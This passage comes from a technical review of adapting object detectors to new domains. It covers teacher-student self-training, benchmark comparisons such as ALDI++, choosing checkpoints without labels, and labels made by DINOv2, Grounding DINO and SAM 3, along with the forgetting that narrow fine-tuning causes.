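Most of the gain comes from using two speeds. The exact share of fast weights matters little, since 5% gave 45.1 and 15% gave 45.2. It is less clear whether it matters which weights are fast, because the published ablations do not include a randomly chosen tenth of the weights. The selection also relies on the pseudo-labels, so if these are wrong, the fast weights are the ones that adapt to the errors.

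When He and colleagues also added the two speeds to a method that keeps the source images, AP50 in fog rose only from 51.2 to 51.6. This method differs in other ways and started from a higher score, but the small gain is consistent with source images already providing much of the stability that a source-free teacher lacks.

A simpler way to slow the teacher is to update it less often. VCR and colleagues found that one update per pass through the data worked better than one per step. Yao and colleagues begin with an update every five steps and lengthen the interval by one step every five passes. With their α of 0.999, the teacher initially needs about 3,500 steps to get halfway to a fixed student, compared with about 690 if it were updated at every step. Ashraf and Bashir note that slowing the teacher has had limited success against collapse. If an error persists in the student, a slower average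 delays its effect on the teacher but doesn't prevent it.

The loop cannot recover after a collapse. With α = 0.999 and an update at every step, the original teacher contributes only 10% of the average after 2,300 steps and 0.1% after 6,900. The rest comes from students trained on increasingly bad labels.

*History-aware adaptive teacher for cross-domain object detection* (2026) addresses wrong labels by saving the best earlier states of the teacher and using them to guide later updates. The method also checks whether different teachers agree on an object's class and position, and adds feature alignment. It reached an AP50 of 42.8 when adapting from Cityscapes to daytime images in BDD100K, but that score does not show how much the saved teachers contributed.

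The paper reports a 9.5-point lead over earlier methods, which is hard to reconcile with other published results. Chen, Wang and colleagues list a score of 40.2 for a 2023 method that also uses FCOS, and 44.8 for a 2025 method with a different detector. The paper's lead over the 2023 method is 2.6 points.

Choosing the best saved teacher is also difficult without target labels. Benchmark researchers have these labels, but a user has to rely on indirect signs such as confidence, which may be high even when a teacher is collapsing. In Jeon and colleagues' camera-trap study, a rule based on confidence did no better than chance at distinguishing helpful updates from harmful ones.

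## Tests that compare retraining methods on equal terms

Papers on adapting detectors usually report a large gain over a source-only model, but the two models often differ in more than their access to target images. Adaptive Teacher, a teacher-student method from 2022, is a typical case. Its published AP50 in fog was 50.9, compared with 23.5 for a source-only model and 42.7 for an oracle, so it recovered 143% of the gap between those two.

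Kay and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one overstate the benefit of adaptation because they include gains from other techniques. Teacher-student methods rely on heavy image alterations, such as blurring, and on weight averaging. Both can also be used when training a detector only on source images, but the source-only models and oracles in earlier papers generally used neither.

The researchers added the two techniques to the reference models for fog. The source-only model rose from 51.9 to 59.1 without training on any foggy images, and the oracle rose from 64.6 to 67.2. The gap that adaptation could close therefore shrank from 12.7 points to 8.1. An adapted detector scoring 66 would beat the original oracle but not the improved one, which may explain some of the earlier reports of adapted detectors beating oracles.

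### Five earlier methods on three shifts

Published scores are also hard to compare because each team used its own software, network and training settings. In fog, Adaptive Teacher's published score was 3.3 points higher than that of another method, Masked Image Consistency. Kay and colleagues found that the two papers had scored their detectors against different versions of the true labels, and correcting this put Masked Image Consistency ahead. When they rebuilt both methods in the same software with the original papers' old network, Adaptive Teacher was well ahead again. The difference was smaller on a newer network.

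Their software, Align and Distill (ALDI), combines up to three losses in each training step. One is the ordinary loss on labelled source images, another measures how far the student is from the teacher on target images, and the third rewards features that look alike in both domains. Switching these on and off in different versions reproduces most of the field's methods. Kay and colleagues rebuilt five:

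- **SADA** aligns features at several levels of the network and uses no pseudo-labels.
- **Unbiased Mean Teacher (UMT)** runs the teacher-student loop on images that a translator has repainted in the style of the other domain.
- **Probabilistic Teacher (PT)** runs the loop with soft targets for both classes and box positions.
- **Adaptive Teacher (AT)** adds alignment of whole-image features to the loop.
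- **Masked Image Consistency (MIC)** adds SADA's alignment and hides blocks of the student's images.

Each method trained the same kind of detector, a Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-50 and pre-trained on COCO. Two of the tests were the usual transfers, one from Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes with three fog densities, and the other from SIM10K to the cars in Cityscapes.

The third test was new and came from fisheries monitoring, where sonar cameras film migrating salmon so that people can count them. Both of its domains are real, whereas the fog and video-game benchmarks each have an artificial one. The images are grey and noisy, and the fish are hard to tell from the background. The source images come from the left bank of the Kenai River in Alaska, and the target is a more difficult site called Channel. Kay and colleagues labelled 168,000 fish in 29,000 new frames from Channel, taken from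 150 videos recorded over two days by three sonar cameras. The adaptation methods used only the frames, while the oracle also used the labels.

The table gives AP50 for the five methods and for ALDI++, the researchers' own.

| Training | Cityscapes → Foggy | SIM10K → Cityscapes | Kenai → Channel (sonar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| SADA | 54.2 | 71.8 | 58.9 |
| UMT | 61.4 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
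| PT | 59.2 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
| AT | 63.3 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| MIC | 61.7 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| ALDI++ | 66.8 | 77.8 | 76.1 |
| Oracle | 67.2 | 86.1 | 77.0 or 73.8 |

The paper gives inconsistent scores for the sonar oracle. Its results table lists 73.8, which is below both MIC and ALDI++, but according to its text, ALDI++ scored 0.9 points below the oracle, which implies an oracle score of 77.0. The higher figure is more plausible because the paper's sonar oracles with other networks or other pre-training scored between 76.7 and 77.1. If 77.0 is right, none of the methods beat the oracle on any of the three shifts.

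All five earlier methods did worse than the source-only model on SIM10K. UMT lost 18 points there after gaining 2.3 in fog, and Kay and colleagues attribute its uneven results to the image translator, which worked much less well on some datasets than on others. PT gained only 0.1 points in fog. Its gain would have been 7.3 points if measured against the weaker source-only model, which scored 51.9.

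Comparing every method with a single source-only model is slightly unfair to SADA, which does not average its weights. Kay and colleagues also trained a separate source-only model to match each method's settings. These models scored about the same, except the one matched to SADA, which scored much lower. In fog, SADA beat a source-only model without the two upgrades by 2.3 points, so alignment helped, but less than the upgrades would have.

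The result on SIM10K also depends on the pre-training. COCO contains real photographs of cars with boxes around them, so the "source-only" detector had learned from labelled real cars before it trained on the video game images. Kay and colleagues repeated the test with a network pre-trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with class labels. The source-only score fell from 76.8 to 61.4, below PT and MIC at 64.3 each and ALDI++ at 69.1.

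The COCO comparison is still valid, since anyone can download a detector pre-trained on COCO and start from there. But pre-training on COCO added 15 points to the source-only model, while the best adaptation method added only 8 to the model without COCO pre-training. This suggests that the five methods failed on SIM10K partly because pre-training had already provided much of the gain they could offer.

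### ALDI++

ALDI++ is simpler than most of the methods it beat because it uses no feature alignment. Its first change is to start both teacher and student from a running average of weights, taken while training on heavily altered source images. The altered images and averaging are meant to improve the early pseudo-labels, whose quality depends on how well the first teacher performs on unfamiliar images.

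The next change is to use soft targets in both stages of Faster R-CNN. The loss on target images has four parts,

L = L_obj + L_rpn + L_cls + L_roi,

where L_obj compares the teacher's and student's scores for whether a candidate region contains any object, L_rpn compares their adjustments to its position, and L_cls and L_roi do the same for the final class and box. The two models always judge the same regions. In the last stage, the teacher receives the student's own candidates and shows the student how to label them.

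The 2019 method left the proposal stage uncorrected. Using soft targets there may help with missed objects. If the teacher gives a pedestrian in the shade an object score of 0.3, the student trains towards 0.3 instead of treating her as background, so she still has some chance of becoming a candidate. In the proposal stage, ALDI++ still trains the student on box positions only where the teacher's object score is at least 0.8, although the paper describes soft targets as removing this threshold.

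Finally, ALDI++ uses equal numbers of source and target images in each batch and alters both heavily.

In fog, ALDI++ scored 3.5 points above the best earlier method and 0.4 below the oracle, recovering 95% of the gap between the source-only model and the oracle. On sonar, it beat MIC by 0.6 points and recovered 91% of the gap, taking the oracle's score as 77.0. On SIM10K, only ALDI++ beat the source-only model, by 1.0 point, or 11% of the gap. (The paper's text gives its lead over the next-best method there as 5.7 points, but the scores in its table differ by 4.7.) The leads of 0.6 and 1.0 are small enough that repeated runs might change them. In the one comparison that Kay and colleagues describe as an average of three runs, the standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.4.

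### Which parts of the training matter

Kay and colleagues also changed one part of the training at a time, always testing on foggy images. These tests started from settings common in earlier work rather than from ALDI++.

| What varied | AP50 in fog |
|---|---|
| **Who makes the pseudo-labels** | |
| The first detector, once, before training | 52.9 |
| The current student | 53.8 |
| A running average of students | 63.5 |
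| **How the student's target images are altered** | |
| Flipped and rescaled | 52.6 |
| Colours also changed | 59.0 |
| Patches also erased | 63.1 |
| **Source images in each batch** | |
| None | 59.3 |
| Half | 64.5 |
| **Labels** | |
| Hard, with a threshold of 0.8 | 63.7 |
| Soft | 64.0 |
| **Feature alignment and self-training** | |
| Alignment alone | 61.7 |
| Self-training alone | 63.7 |
| Both | 63.9 |

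Averaging the teacher and altering the student's images had the largest effects, about 10 points each. Without either one, self-training scored 1 or 2 points above a plain source-only model (51.9) and well below a source-only model with the two upgrades (59.1). This agrees with the expansion theorem, which does not cover plain self-training. It also suggests that labelling the target images once, as Khodabandeh and colleagues did in 2019, misses most of the possible gain from self-training in fog.

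Soft targets improved results by only 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.4 between runs with soft targets. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found gains of up to 3.5 points, but their pseudo-labels stayed fixed during training. A teacher-student loop keeps relabelling the images, so a hard threshold may do less lasting harm. Soft targets still have a practical advantage, because the user has one less threshold to set without labels.

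Removing the source images lowered the score from 64.5 to 59.3, which is no better than the upgraded source-only model's score. Kay and colleagues conclude that self-training needs source images to be of any benefit. However, the detector in this test started from training with weak alterations, and a source-only model trained that way scores about 52. Training on foggy images alone therefore probably improved the detector by several points, which would fit the gains reported for source-free methods. Heavy alterations and averaging can add at least as much without any foggy images.

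Feature alignment raised the source-only model by 2.6 points but added only 0.2 to self-training, perhaps partly because self-training already aligns the domains. Kay and colleagues fitted bell curves to each network's features for source and target images and measured the distance between them. Teacher-student self-training alone greatly reduced this distance, although its loss has no alignment term. On fog and sonar images, it reduced the distance more than adversarial alignment did. Alignment also made training less stable, and its best form differed between datasets.

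ALDI++ trains on source images before it starts self-training on pseudo-labels. Compared with starting self-training directly from COCO weights, this raised the score by 4.7 points and cut training time to about a tenth. A large part of the method's success therefore comes from this initial training.

### Stronger networks and other detectors

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and a practitioner today could start from a better network. Kay and colleagues tried ALDI++ with two vision transformers (ViT-B and the larger ViT-L) and a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L. They also built a version for YOLOv5, a one-pass detector.

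| Network or detector | Shift | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Fog | 68.1 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 45% |
| ViT-L | Fog | 70.2 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 82% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Fog | 58.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | Fog | 58.8 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 49% |
| ViT-B | SIM10K | 81.7 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 1% |
| YOLOv5 | SIM10K | 75.0 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 0% |
| ViT-B | Sonar | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 27% |
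| YOLOv5 | Sonar | 60.2 | 52.4 | 76.7 | −47% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B reduced the gain from adaptation on every shift: from 7.7 points to 2.9 in fog, from 1.0 to 0.1 on SIM10K, and from 9.4 to 2.1 on sonar. Kay and colleagues suggest that adaptation may help less as networks improve. However, the gain in fog rose again to 5.9 points with ViT-L, the strongest network tested.

The choice of network can matter more than adaptation. In fog, a source-only ViT-B detector scored 68.1, higher than both ResNet-50 with ALDI++ and the ResNet-50 oracle. It also scored higher on SIM10K. On sonar, however, the adapted ResNet-50 detector scored 76.1 and the unadapted ViT-B detector 69.0. Sonar images look very different from the photographs used for pre-training, so what a network learned from those photographs may be less useful there.

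Changing the network hurt earlier methods more. In fog with ViT-B, MIC scored 70.6 and was the only one of the five that still beat the source-only model. AT, the best of the five with ResNet-50, fell 1.5 points short of it.

The YOLOv5 detector lost nearly 8 points on the sonar shift, where ResNet-50 had gained over 9. The researchers had kept ALDI++'s settings unchanged, so tuning might have prevented the loss. But a user would first have to notice the loss, which requires labelled sonar images.

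### Choosing a model without target labels

For every score they report, Kay and colleagues used labelled target images to choose the detector's settings and checkpoint (saved version). The labels never entered the training loss. This is normal practice, and the rules of the sonar benchmark even allow researchers to select models on the test images, so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

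A user who adapts a detector because they have no target labels cannot do any of this. Kay and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that adaptation may bring no improvement when researchers select models under realistic conditions, and they regard their own results as an upper bound.

In *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared ways of picking a checkpoint from a training run without labels. They used 12 runs, training detectors with four adaptation methods on each of three shifts (photographs to clip art, Cityscapes to dense fog, and SIM10K to Cityscapes).

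The simplest choice is the last checkpoint. Its average precision over the 12 runs was 39.3, compared with 43.4 for the best checkpoints, chosen using target labels. Two runs, both on SIM10K, account for about two thirds of that difference. AT fell from a peak of 47.4 to 28.4 by the end of training, and Contrastive Mean Teacher, a related method, fell from 55.5 to 42.4. In the other ten runs, the last checkpoint was on average 1.7 points below the best.

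Using labels to choose a checkpoint can also change which method ranks first. On SIM10K, Contrastive Mean Teacher ranked first of the four methods when each was scored at its best checkpoint, but third when each was scored at its last. The plain teacher-student loop scored almost as high at its best checkpoint and lost only half a point by the end, so it would have been the better choice for someone without labels.

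Several substitutes for labels already existed, most of them designed for classifiers:

- **Confidence.** Pick the checkpoint with the highest average confidence on target images, or the one with the most predictions above a threshold.
- **Entropy.** Pick the checkpoint whose class probabilities are least spread out.
- **Feature distance.** Pick the checkpoint whose features differ least between source and target images.
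- **Transfer Score.** Combine the evenness of the classifier's weights with measures of how well its features transfer and separate the classes.
- **Box stability.** Switch off random parts of the detector's features and pick the checkpoint whose boxes move least.

Yu and colleagues added their own method, the Detection Adaptation Score. The last column shows how much of the difference between the final and the best checkpoint each method recovered.

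| How the checkpoint was chosen | Average precision over 12 runs | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 39.3 | – |
| Box stability | 38.9 | −8% |
| Entropy | 39.8 | 12% |
| Transfer Score | 40.1 | 20% |
| Feature distance | 40.1 | 21% |
| Average confidence | 40.3 | 25% |
| Share above a threshold (best of three thresholds) | 40.5 | 29% |
| Detection Adaptation Score | 42.5 | 79% |
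| Best checkpoint, by target labels | 43.4 | 100% |

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because of confirmation bias. When AT adapted a model from photographs to clip art, the existing scores mostly kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked and then fell by 5.9 points.

Every existing method selected a checkpoint worse than the last one in at least one run, sometimes by a wide margin. One detector lost 9.2 points in fog when box stability selected its checkpoint, and another lost 8.0 with feature distance. Box stability was the worst method on average, but for Contrastive Mean Teacher on SIM10K it selected a far better checkpoint than any other method, within a point of the peak.

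**How the new score works.** The Detection Adaptation Score adds two measurements. For the first, Yu and colleagues shift a detector's weights by a small random amount of fixed size and run both versions on the target images. They pair up the two sets of detections and give each pair the cost

d = KL(p, p̃) − IoU(b, b̃),

where p and b are the class probabilities and box from the original detector, and p̃ and b̃ are those from the altered copy. If the boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.9 and the divergence between the probabilities is 0.05, the cost is −0.85. If the overlap is 0.6 and the divergence 0.4, it is −0.2. A low average cost means that the detector gives much the same answers after the change. The reasoning is that training sometimes settles in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the error sharply, and that such models tend to do worse on new data.

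The other measurement uses the detector's features, averaged for each class separately in source and target images. It divides the distance between different classes by the distance between the source and target averages of the same class. A high ratio means that the features of target cars, for example, are close to those of source cars and far from those of source or target buses. Both measurements are rescaled from 0 to 1 within each training run, and the checkpoint with the highest sum is selected.

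The new score never chose a checkpoint worse than the run's last, and it chose the best one in five of the 12 runs. Nearly half of its average gain over the last checkpoint comes from AT's collapse on SIM10K, which feature distance also detected. It fell furthest short with Contrastive Mean Teacher on the same shift, where it chose a checkpoint that scored 48.8 when another scored 55.5. In fog, it chose the last checkpoint of the plain teacher-student loop, which scored 45.7, although average confidence chose one that scored 47.0.

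The formula ignores missed objects, which is a weakness for adaptation. When the two versions of the detector return different numbers of boxes, the score pairs only as many as the shorter list contains. If the original finds ten objects and the altered copy finds five of them, the other five add nothing to the cost. Neither does an object that both versions miss. A detector that no longer detects people in fog could therefore appear perfectly stable. The class averages offer limited protection because, for target images, they rely on the detector's own class probabilities.

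Yu and colleagues also used the score to tune AT in fog, separately varying the weights of the alignment loss and the pseudo-label loss. Selecting by the score gave an average precision of 48.7 both times, and the score's correlation with true accuracy was 0.87 for the alignment weight and 0.94 for the pseudo-label weight. Selecting by average confidence gave 48.0 and 47.6. When the alignment weight varied, higher confidence tended to go with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.35). However, selecting by feature distance led to the same settings as the new score, and the gain over average confidence was only about a point.

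These tests only rank checkpoints and settings within one adaptation method, but a user must also decide whether to replace the original detector. The score does not estimate accuracy, so the best checkpoint of a failed run would still score high relative to the others. It also needs source images to compute the class averages, which rules it out for most source-free adaptation. The four methods tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the score would work with ALDI++ or later methods.

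### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a fair comparison with honest model selection would normally report a single AP50, which would leave some questions open. Deshmukh and colleagues object in their 2026 review of the field that this score combines several kinds of failure. Two detectors can both score 60, one because it misses many pedestrians and the other because it finds them but draws poor boxes. The first is a worse source of pseudo-labels for retraining and probably a worse choice for use in a car.

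They propose reporting four further measurements on target images:

1. the share of true objects that at least one candidate box covers;
2. the share of objects the detector classifies correctly when given the true boxes;
3. the average position error of the boxes that match an object;
4. the calibration error, which compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct.

If a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of about 0.8 and 50 of them are correct, its calibration error for that group is 0.3. AP50 does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. According to the review, hardly any of the methods it covers directly address calibration or the coverage of candidate boxes. But the review's classification is coarse. It lists Align and Distill among the alignment methods, although its method, ALDI++, uses no alignment. It also does not list the paper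 as addressing candidate coverage, although ALDI++ trains the proposal stage on soft targets.

Kay and colleagues report only AP50, which does not show whether ALDI++ improves by finding more objects or by locating and classifying them better. They also inspected a few randomly chosen images. In fog, UMT and PT drew more false boxes than ALDI++. On SIM10K, most earlier methods missed more cars than ALDI++, and MIC and SADA mistook lines on the road for large objects. On sonar, every method missed the most distant fish, which were largely hidden by the background texture.

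The reference labels contain errors too. Software derives the boxes in Foggy Cityscapes from outlines that people drew for another purpose, and Kay and colleagues found boxes where there was no object. They suspect that these errors explain why ALDI++ outscored the oracle in fog, 63.9 to 62.4, with ImageNet pre-training. An oracle that trains on bad boxes can learn to reproduce them, so its score isn't always an upper limit for other methods.

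Deshmukh and colleagues also criticise the choice of shifts in benchmarks, arguing in their review that methods tuned on artificial shifts do poorly on real ones, where appearance, layout and the mix of classes all change together. Most benchmarks pair one source with one target, contain the same classes in both, and rely heavily on artificial images. A deployed detector may encounter one new place after another, some with kinds of object missing from its training data.

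The fair comparison supports this only in part. ALDI++, MIC and AT took the top three places on all three shifts, and ALDI++ gained the most on sonar, the one shift between two real domains. But the sonar test has a single class and uses the same kind of sensor at both sites. Self-training in the same software did much worse on the weed surveys, where crop, species and plant size also changed.

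## Labels from general-purpose models and from people

The retraining methods described so far take their target labels from the detector that needs adapting, or from a running average of it. Softer targets and slower teachers limit the damage from the detector's mistakes, but they can't supply a box for a pedestrian it never finds. Better labels have to come from a much larger model trained on broad data, or from people who label a small share of the target images.

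### A labeller built on DINOv2

DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images to turn each small patch of a picture into numerical features. It does not detect objects by itself. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander use it to build a labeller for target images:

1. They add a Faster R-CNN detection head to the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and train only the head, on labelled source images. DINOv2's own weights stay frozen, so the narrow source data cannot overwrite them.
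2. They run this labeller once over the target images and keep the boxes that score above 0.8.
3. They train a much smaller student on the source images with human labels and on the target images with these fixed labels.

The student also learns to make its features resemble those of a smaller DINOv2 model on both source and target images. This aligns the two domains without using labels. The full method is called DINO Teacher.

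The student never influences the labeller, so training can't raise a wrong label's score from one round to the next, but it can't improve the labels either. To find out how much the labels mattered, Lavoie and colleagues started from Adaptive Teacher and replaced each of its two main parts separately, with Cityscapes as the source and daytime BDD100K images as the target. The table gives AP50.

| Source of the target labels | Adversarial alignment | Alignment to DINOv2 |
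|---|---|---|
| Running average of the student | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 labeller | 46.8 | 47.8 |

Changing the labels added 12.5 to 15 points, compared with 1 to 3.5 for changing the alignment. In Kay and colleagues' fog tests, labelling the target images once, before training, lost most of the possible gain, but those labels came from an ordinary source detector. Fixed labels seem to limit the gain much less when a better model makes them.

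The next table adds ACDC's real driving images, split by condition. The oracle here is the same student trained on source and target images with true labels.

| Target | Source-only | Adaptive Teacher | DINO Teacher | DINOv2 labeller itself | Oracle | Share of gap recovered by DINO Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 29.1 | 31.8 | 47.8 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 83% |
| Fog | 61.2 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.8 | 70.3 | 81% |
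| Night | 19.7 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 37.2 | 95% |
| Rain | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.0 | 47.3 | 44.0 | 29% |
| Snow | 46.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 94% |

On BDD100K, Adaptive Teacher recovered only 12% of the gap. DINO Teacher recovered 74% when the reference is a detector trained on BDD100K's true labels alone, which scored 54.4. All the students used heavy image alterations and averaged weights, so the comparison avoids the main fault that Kay and colleagues found in earlier comparisons. However, the shares for the ACDC conditions are rough, because each condition has only 400 training images and about 100 test images.

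The rain result is odd because the labeller scored higher than the oracle, yet its student barely improved. One possible reason is that AP50 counts all of the labeller's boxes, including low-confidence ones, while the student trains only on those with confidence above 0.8. Lavoie and colleagues also suspect that students overfit the labels of such small target sets.

Making the labeller larger had a limited effect on the student. Replacing an 86-million-parameter DINOv2 with the largest version raised the labeller's score on BDD100K from 42.7 to 51.1, but the student's only from 46.0 to 47.8. With the two smaller labellers, the student scored higher than its labeller, presumably because it also learned from correct source labels. Anyone whose hardware can run the largest labeller would do better to deploy it directly, since it beats the student by 3.3 points. Part of the apparent adaptation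 is therefore distillation from a large network to a small one.

### Labelling without source images

Training a DINOv2 labeller requires labelled source images, which a source-free user does not have. *Beyond Boundaries* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes object names as text and draws boxes around the objects that match. It can label target images "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task.

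They combine its boxes with those of an ordinary averaged teacher. Boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.7 form a group, whatever their classes. Each box in the group gets a weight proportional to 1/H(p), where

H(p) = −Σ꜀ p(c) log p(c)

is the entropy of its class probabilities, which is low when the model is sure. The weighted averages of the boxes and probabilities become the label.

Suppose the teacher assigns a cyclist probabilities of 90% for "rider" and 10% for "person", while Grounding DINO assigns 40% and 60%. The entropies are 0.33 and 0.67, so the teacher's prediction gets about two thirds of the weight, and the combined label is "rider" with a probability of 74%. Common ways of removing duplicates compare only boxes of the same class, so they would keep both boxes here and the student would train on contradictory labels.

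The method also aligns the student's features with DINOv2's, both patch by patch and object by object. The detector is Deformable DETR.

| Shift | Source-only AP50 | Adapted AP50 | Oracle AP50 | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Foggy | 29.6 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 92% |
| SIM10K → Cityscapes | 50.8 | 67.4 | 75.9 | 66% |
| KITTI → Cityscapes | 33.9 | 54.7 | 75.9 | 50% |
| Cityscapes → BDD100K | 28.3 | 43.0 | 66.2 | 39% |

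The 92% in fog is less impressive than it looks because the oracle is weak. A source-only detector with a stronger network, Swin-B, scored 46.2 without training on any foggy images. The general-purpose models also account for only part of the gain. The plain teacher-student loop reached 42.3, and an earlier method by Yao and colleagues, which used no such models, reached 44.9 with the same source-only score and oracle.

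With both kinds of alignment switched on, the student scored 47.1 when trained on the teacher's and Grounding DINO's labels combined, compared with 45.0 on the teacher's alone and 43.3 on Grounding DINO's alone. Keeping only the boxes that both models had found lowered the score to 43.2. Requiring agreement makes labels more reliable, but it discards every object that one of the models missed, and in fog those omissions evidently reduced accuracy more than the false boxes did.

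**Weaknesses of zero-shot labels.** Grounding DINO's performance is very uneven, which its overall scores don't show. The table compares it with the adapted detector, which uses the smaller ResNet-50 network.

| Target | Grounding DINO, all classes | Grounding DINO, riders | Adapted detector, all classes | Adapted detector, riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 34.3 | 16.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
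| ACDC fog | 56.2 | 18.8 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| ACDC night | 27.9 | 3.1 | 23.0 | 18.3 |
| ACDC rain | 37.3 | 5.4 | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| ACDC snow | 51.1 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 51.3 |

In all four kinds of bad real-world conditions, the untrained general model beat the adapted detector overall but found almost no riders. The label convention is the most likely reason it missed them. Cityscapes and ACDC label anyone on a bicycle or motorcycle "rider", while a model that works from ordinary language tends to label them "person". Yao and colleagues show an example of this. However, an adapted detector with Swin-B, the network that Grounding DINO uses, beat Grounding DINO in every condition, by 1 to 7 points on ACDC.

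The general models slow down training, which took 79% longer than the plain loop, but the finished detector runs at its usual speed.

### Tuning SAM 3 on a few labels first

A few human labels can show a general-purpose model what the class names mean in a particular dataset. SAM 3 takes a short phrase and returns an outline and a confidence score for every matching object in an image. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune SAM 3 on about 5% of the target images, which are human-labeled, let it label the rest, and train a small YOLOv11 detector on both sets. They tune only the detection head and the class representations, and freeze the parts of SAM 3 that process images and text.

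To guard against wrong labels, the small detector's training weights each label in proportion to SAM 3's confidence in it. Boxes with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.5 get zero weight, but they remain in place so that training does not treat those regions as background.

These experiments have no source domain. The "before" score comes from a detector trained only on the human-labelled 5%. The table gives AP, not AP50, for the medium-sized YOLOv11.

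| Dataset | SAM 3, untuned | SAM 3, tuned | Detector, human labels only | + its own pseudo-labels | + SAM 3's labels | Detector, all images labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted garbage | 31.2 | 58.8 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Industrial (Fruitjes) | 11.1 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| Drone images | 26.1 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Floating waste | 18.8 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
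| Pigs | 2.4 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| X-rays | 0.1 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 77.1 |

On garbage, SAM 3's labels closed 89% of the performance gap between labelling 5% of the images and labelling all of them, compared with 24% for ordinary self-training. The figures for floating waste were 26% and 18%. On X-rays, SAM 3's labels made the detector worse.

Without tuning, SAM 3 was almost useless on the X-ray and pig datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had trouble with specialised anatomical classes and with differences between breeds, though their scores are not enough to confirm this. Tuning helped a lot, but on both datasets the tuned model was still no better than a small detector trained on the same few labels, so its labels could add little. On the other four datasets, the tuned model was better than the small detector, and its labels helped. A user can check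 which model is better before labelling anything else by holding back some of the human-labelled images and comparing the two models on them.

The garbage experiments also come close to a direct answer on whether better labels do more than better tolerance of bad ones. They used the smallest YOLOv11 throughout:

| Training | AP |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 32.5 |
| + the detector's own pseudo-labels | 37.9 |
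| + labels from untuned SAM 3 instead | 32.7 |
| + labels from tuned SAM 3 instead | 48.9 |
| + weighting by confidence | 50.3 |
| + keeping doubtful boxes out of the background | 50.5 |

Replacing the detector's own labels with those from the tuned SAM 3 added 11 points, while the two safeguards together added less than 2. Labels from the untuned SAM 3 were worse than the detector's own, so size and broad training alone did not make it a good labeller. These results come from one dataset and apparently one training run per setting. The safeguards might also have helped more with poor labels, because good labels left them less to correct.

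The choice of general model mattered too. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, without the safeguards, the student trained on labels from tuned SAM 3 scored 48.0. Students trained on labels from tuned Grounding DINO and a large YOLOv11 scored 43.2 and 39.2. SAM 3 itself can seldom be deployed because it processes 2.9 images per second on a small onboard computer, compared with 188 for the medium YOLOv11.

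### What narrow fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning a general model on a few classes can damage its ability to detect everything else. A detector on a farm vehicle might learn to detect 22 kinds of crop and equipment but become worse at detecting a dog. The usual tests would not reveal this, because they contain only the 22 classes.

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured the damage on 21,861 objects in COCO photographs whose classes were missing from the fine-tuning data. They computed

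C_τ = share of these objects for which max IoU(r, b) ≥ τ,

where b is the true box and the maximum runs over the detector's 300 top-ranked regions r. Class names play no part, so the measure captures only whether the detector still proposes a box there.

The clearest case is OWLv2, a detector that works from text as Grounding DINO does. The researchers fine-tuned it on 185 images with 22 classes. Its AP on those classes rose from 63.8 to 79.8. For the COCO objects outside them, the results were:

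| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with a box at IoU 0.5 | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Objects with a box at IoU 0.7 | 90.1% | 37.8% |
| AP, which also requires the right name | 55.6 | 7.2 |

OWLv2 therefore lost most of its ability to classify these objects but still put at least a rough box on most of them. Three other detectors also lost 1 to 18 points of coverage at an IoU of 0.5.

Treating unlabelled objects as background during training does much harm in self-training, but it caused only a small part of the lost coverage here. When Bui and colleagues excluded from the training loss any unlabelled region where the original model detected an object, they prevented only 5–16% of the lost coverage at an IoU of 0.5 on the two detectors they tested. Ranking caused a larger part. Fine-tuned YOLOX still produced a box near almost every object, but many of these boxes no longer ranked in the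 top 300. At an IoU of 0.7, about half of the lost coverage remained even when every candidate box counted, because the boxes had moved.

A simple repair needs no further training. It mixes a quarter of the original model back into the fine-tuned one:

θ = 0.75 θ_fine-tuned + 0.25 θ_original.

This restored some coverage on all three detectors tested and lowered accuracy on the new classes by at most 2.5 points. Freezing most of the network can also help. Training only two of OWLv2's image-processing layers reduced coverage at an IoU of 0.5 by just 0.3 points, but no single rule about how much to freeze worked for every detector.

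This loss hardly matters for a model like SAM 3 that only labels images, because the user wants labels only for the listed classes, but it does matter for a deployed detector that has to react to unexpected obstacles. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels, so whether retraining on pseudo-labels causes the same loss is an open question. A higher AP50 on the target classes would not rule it out.

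### Four source-free methods with a few human labels

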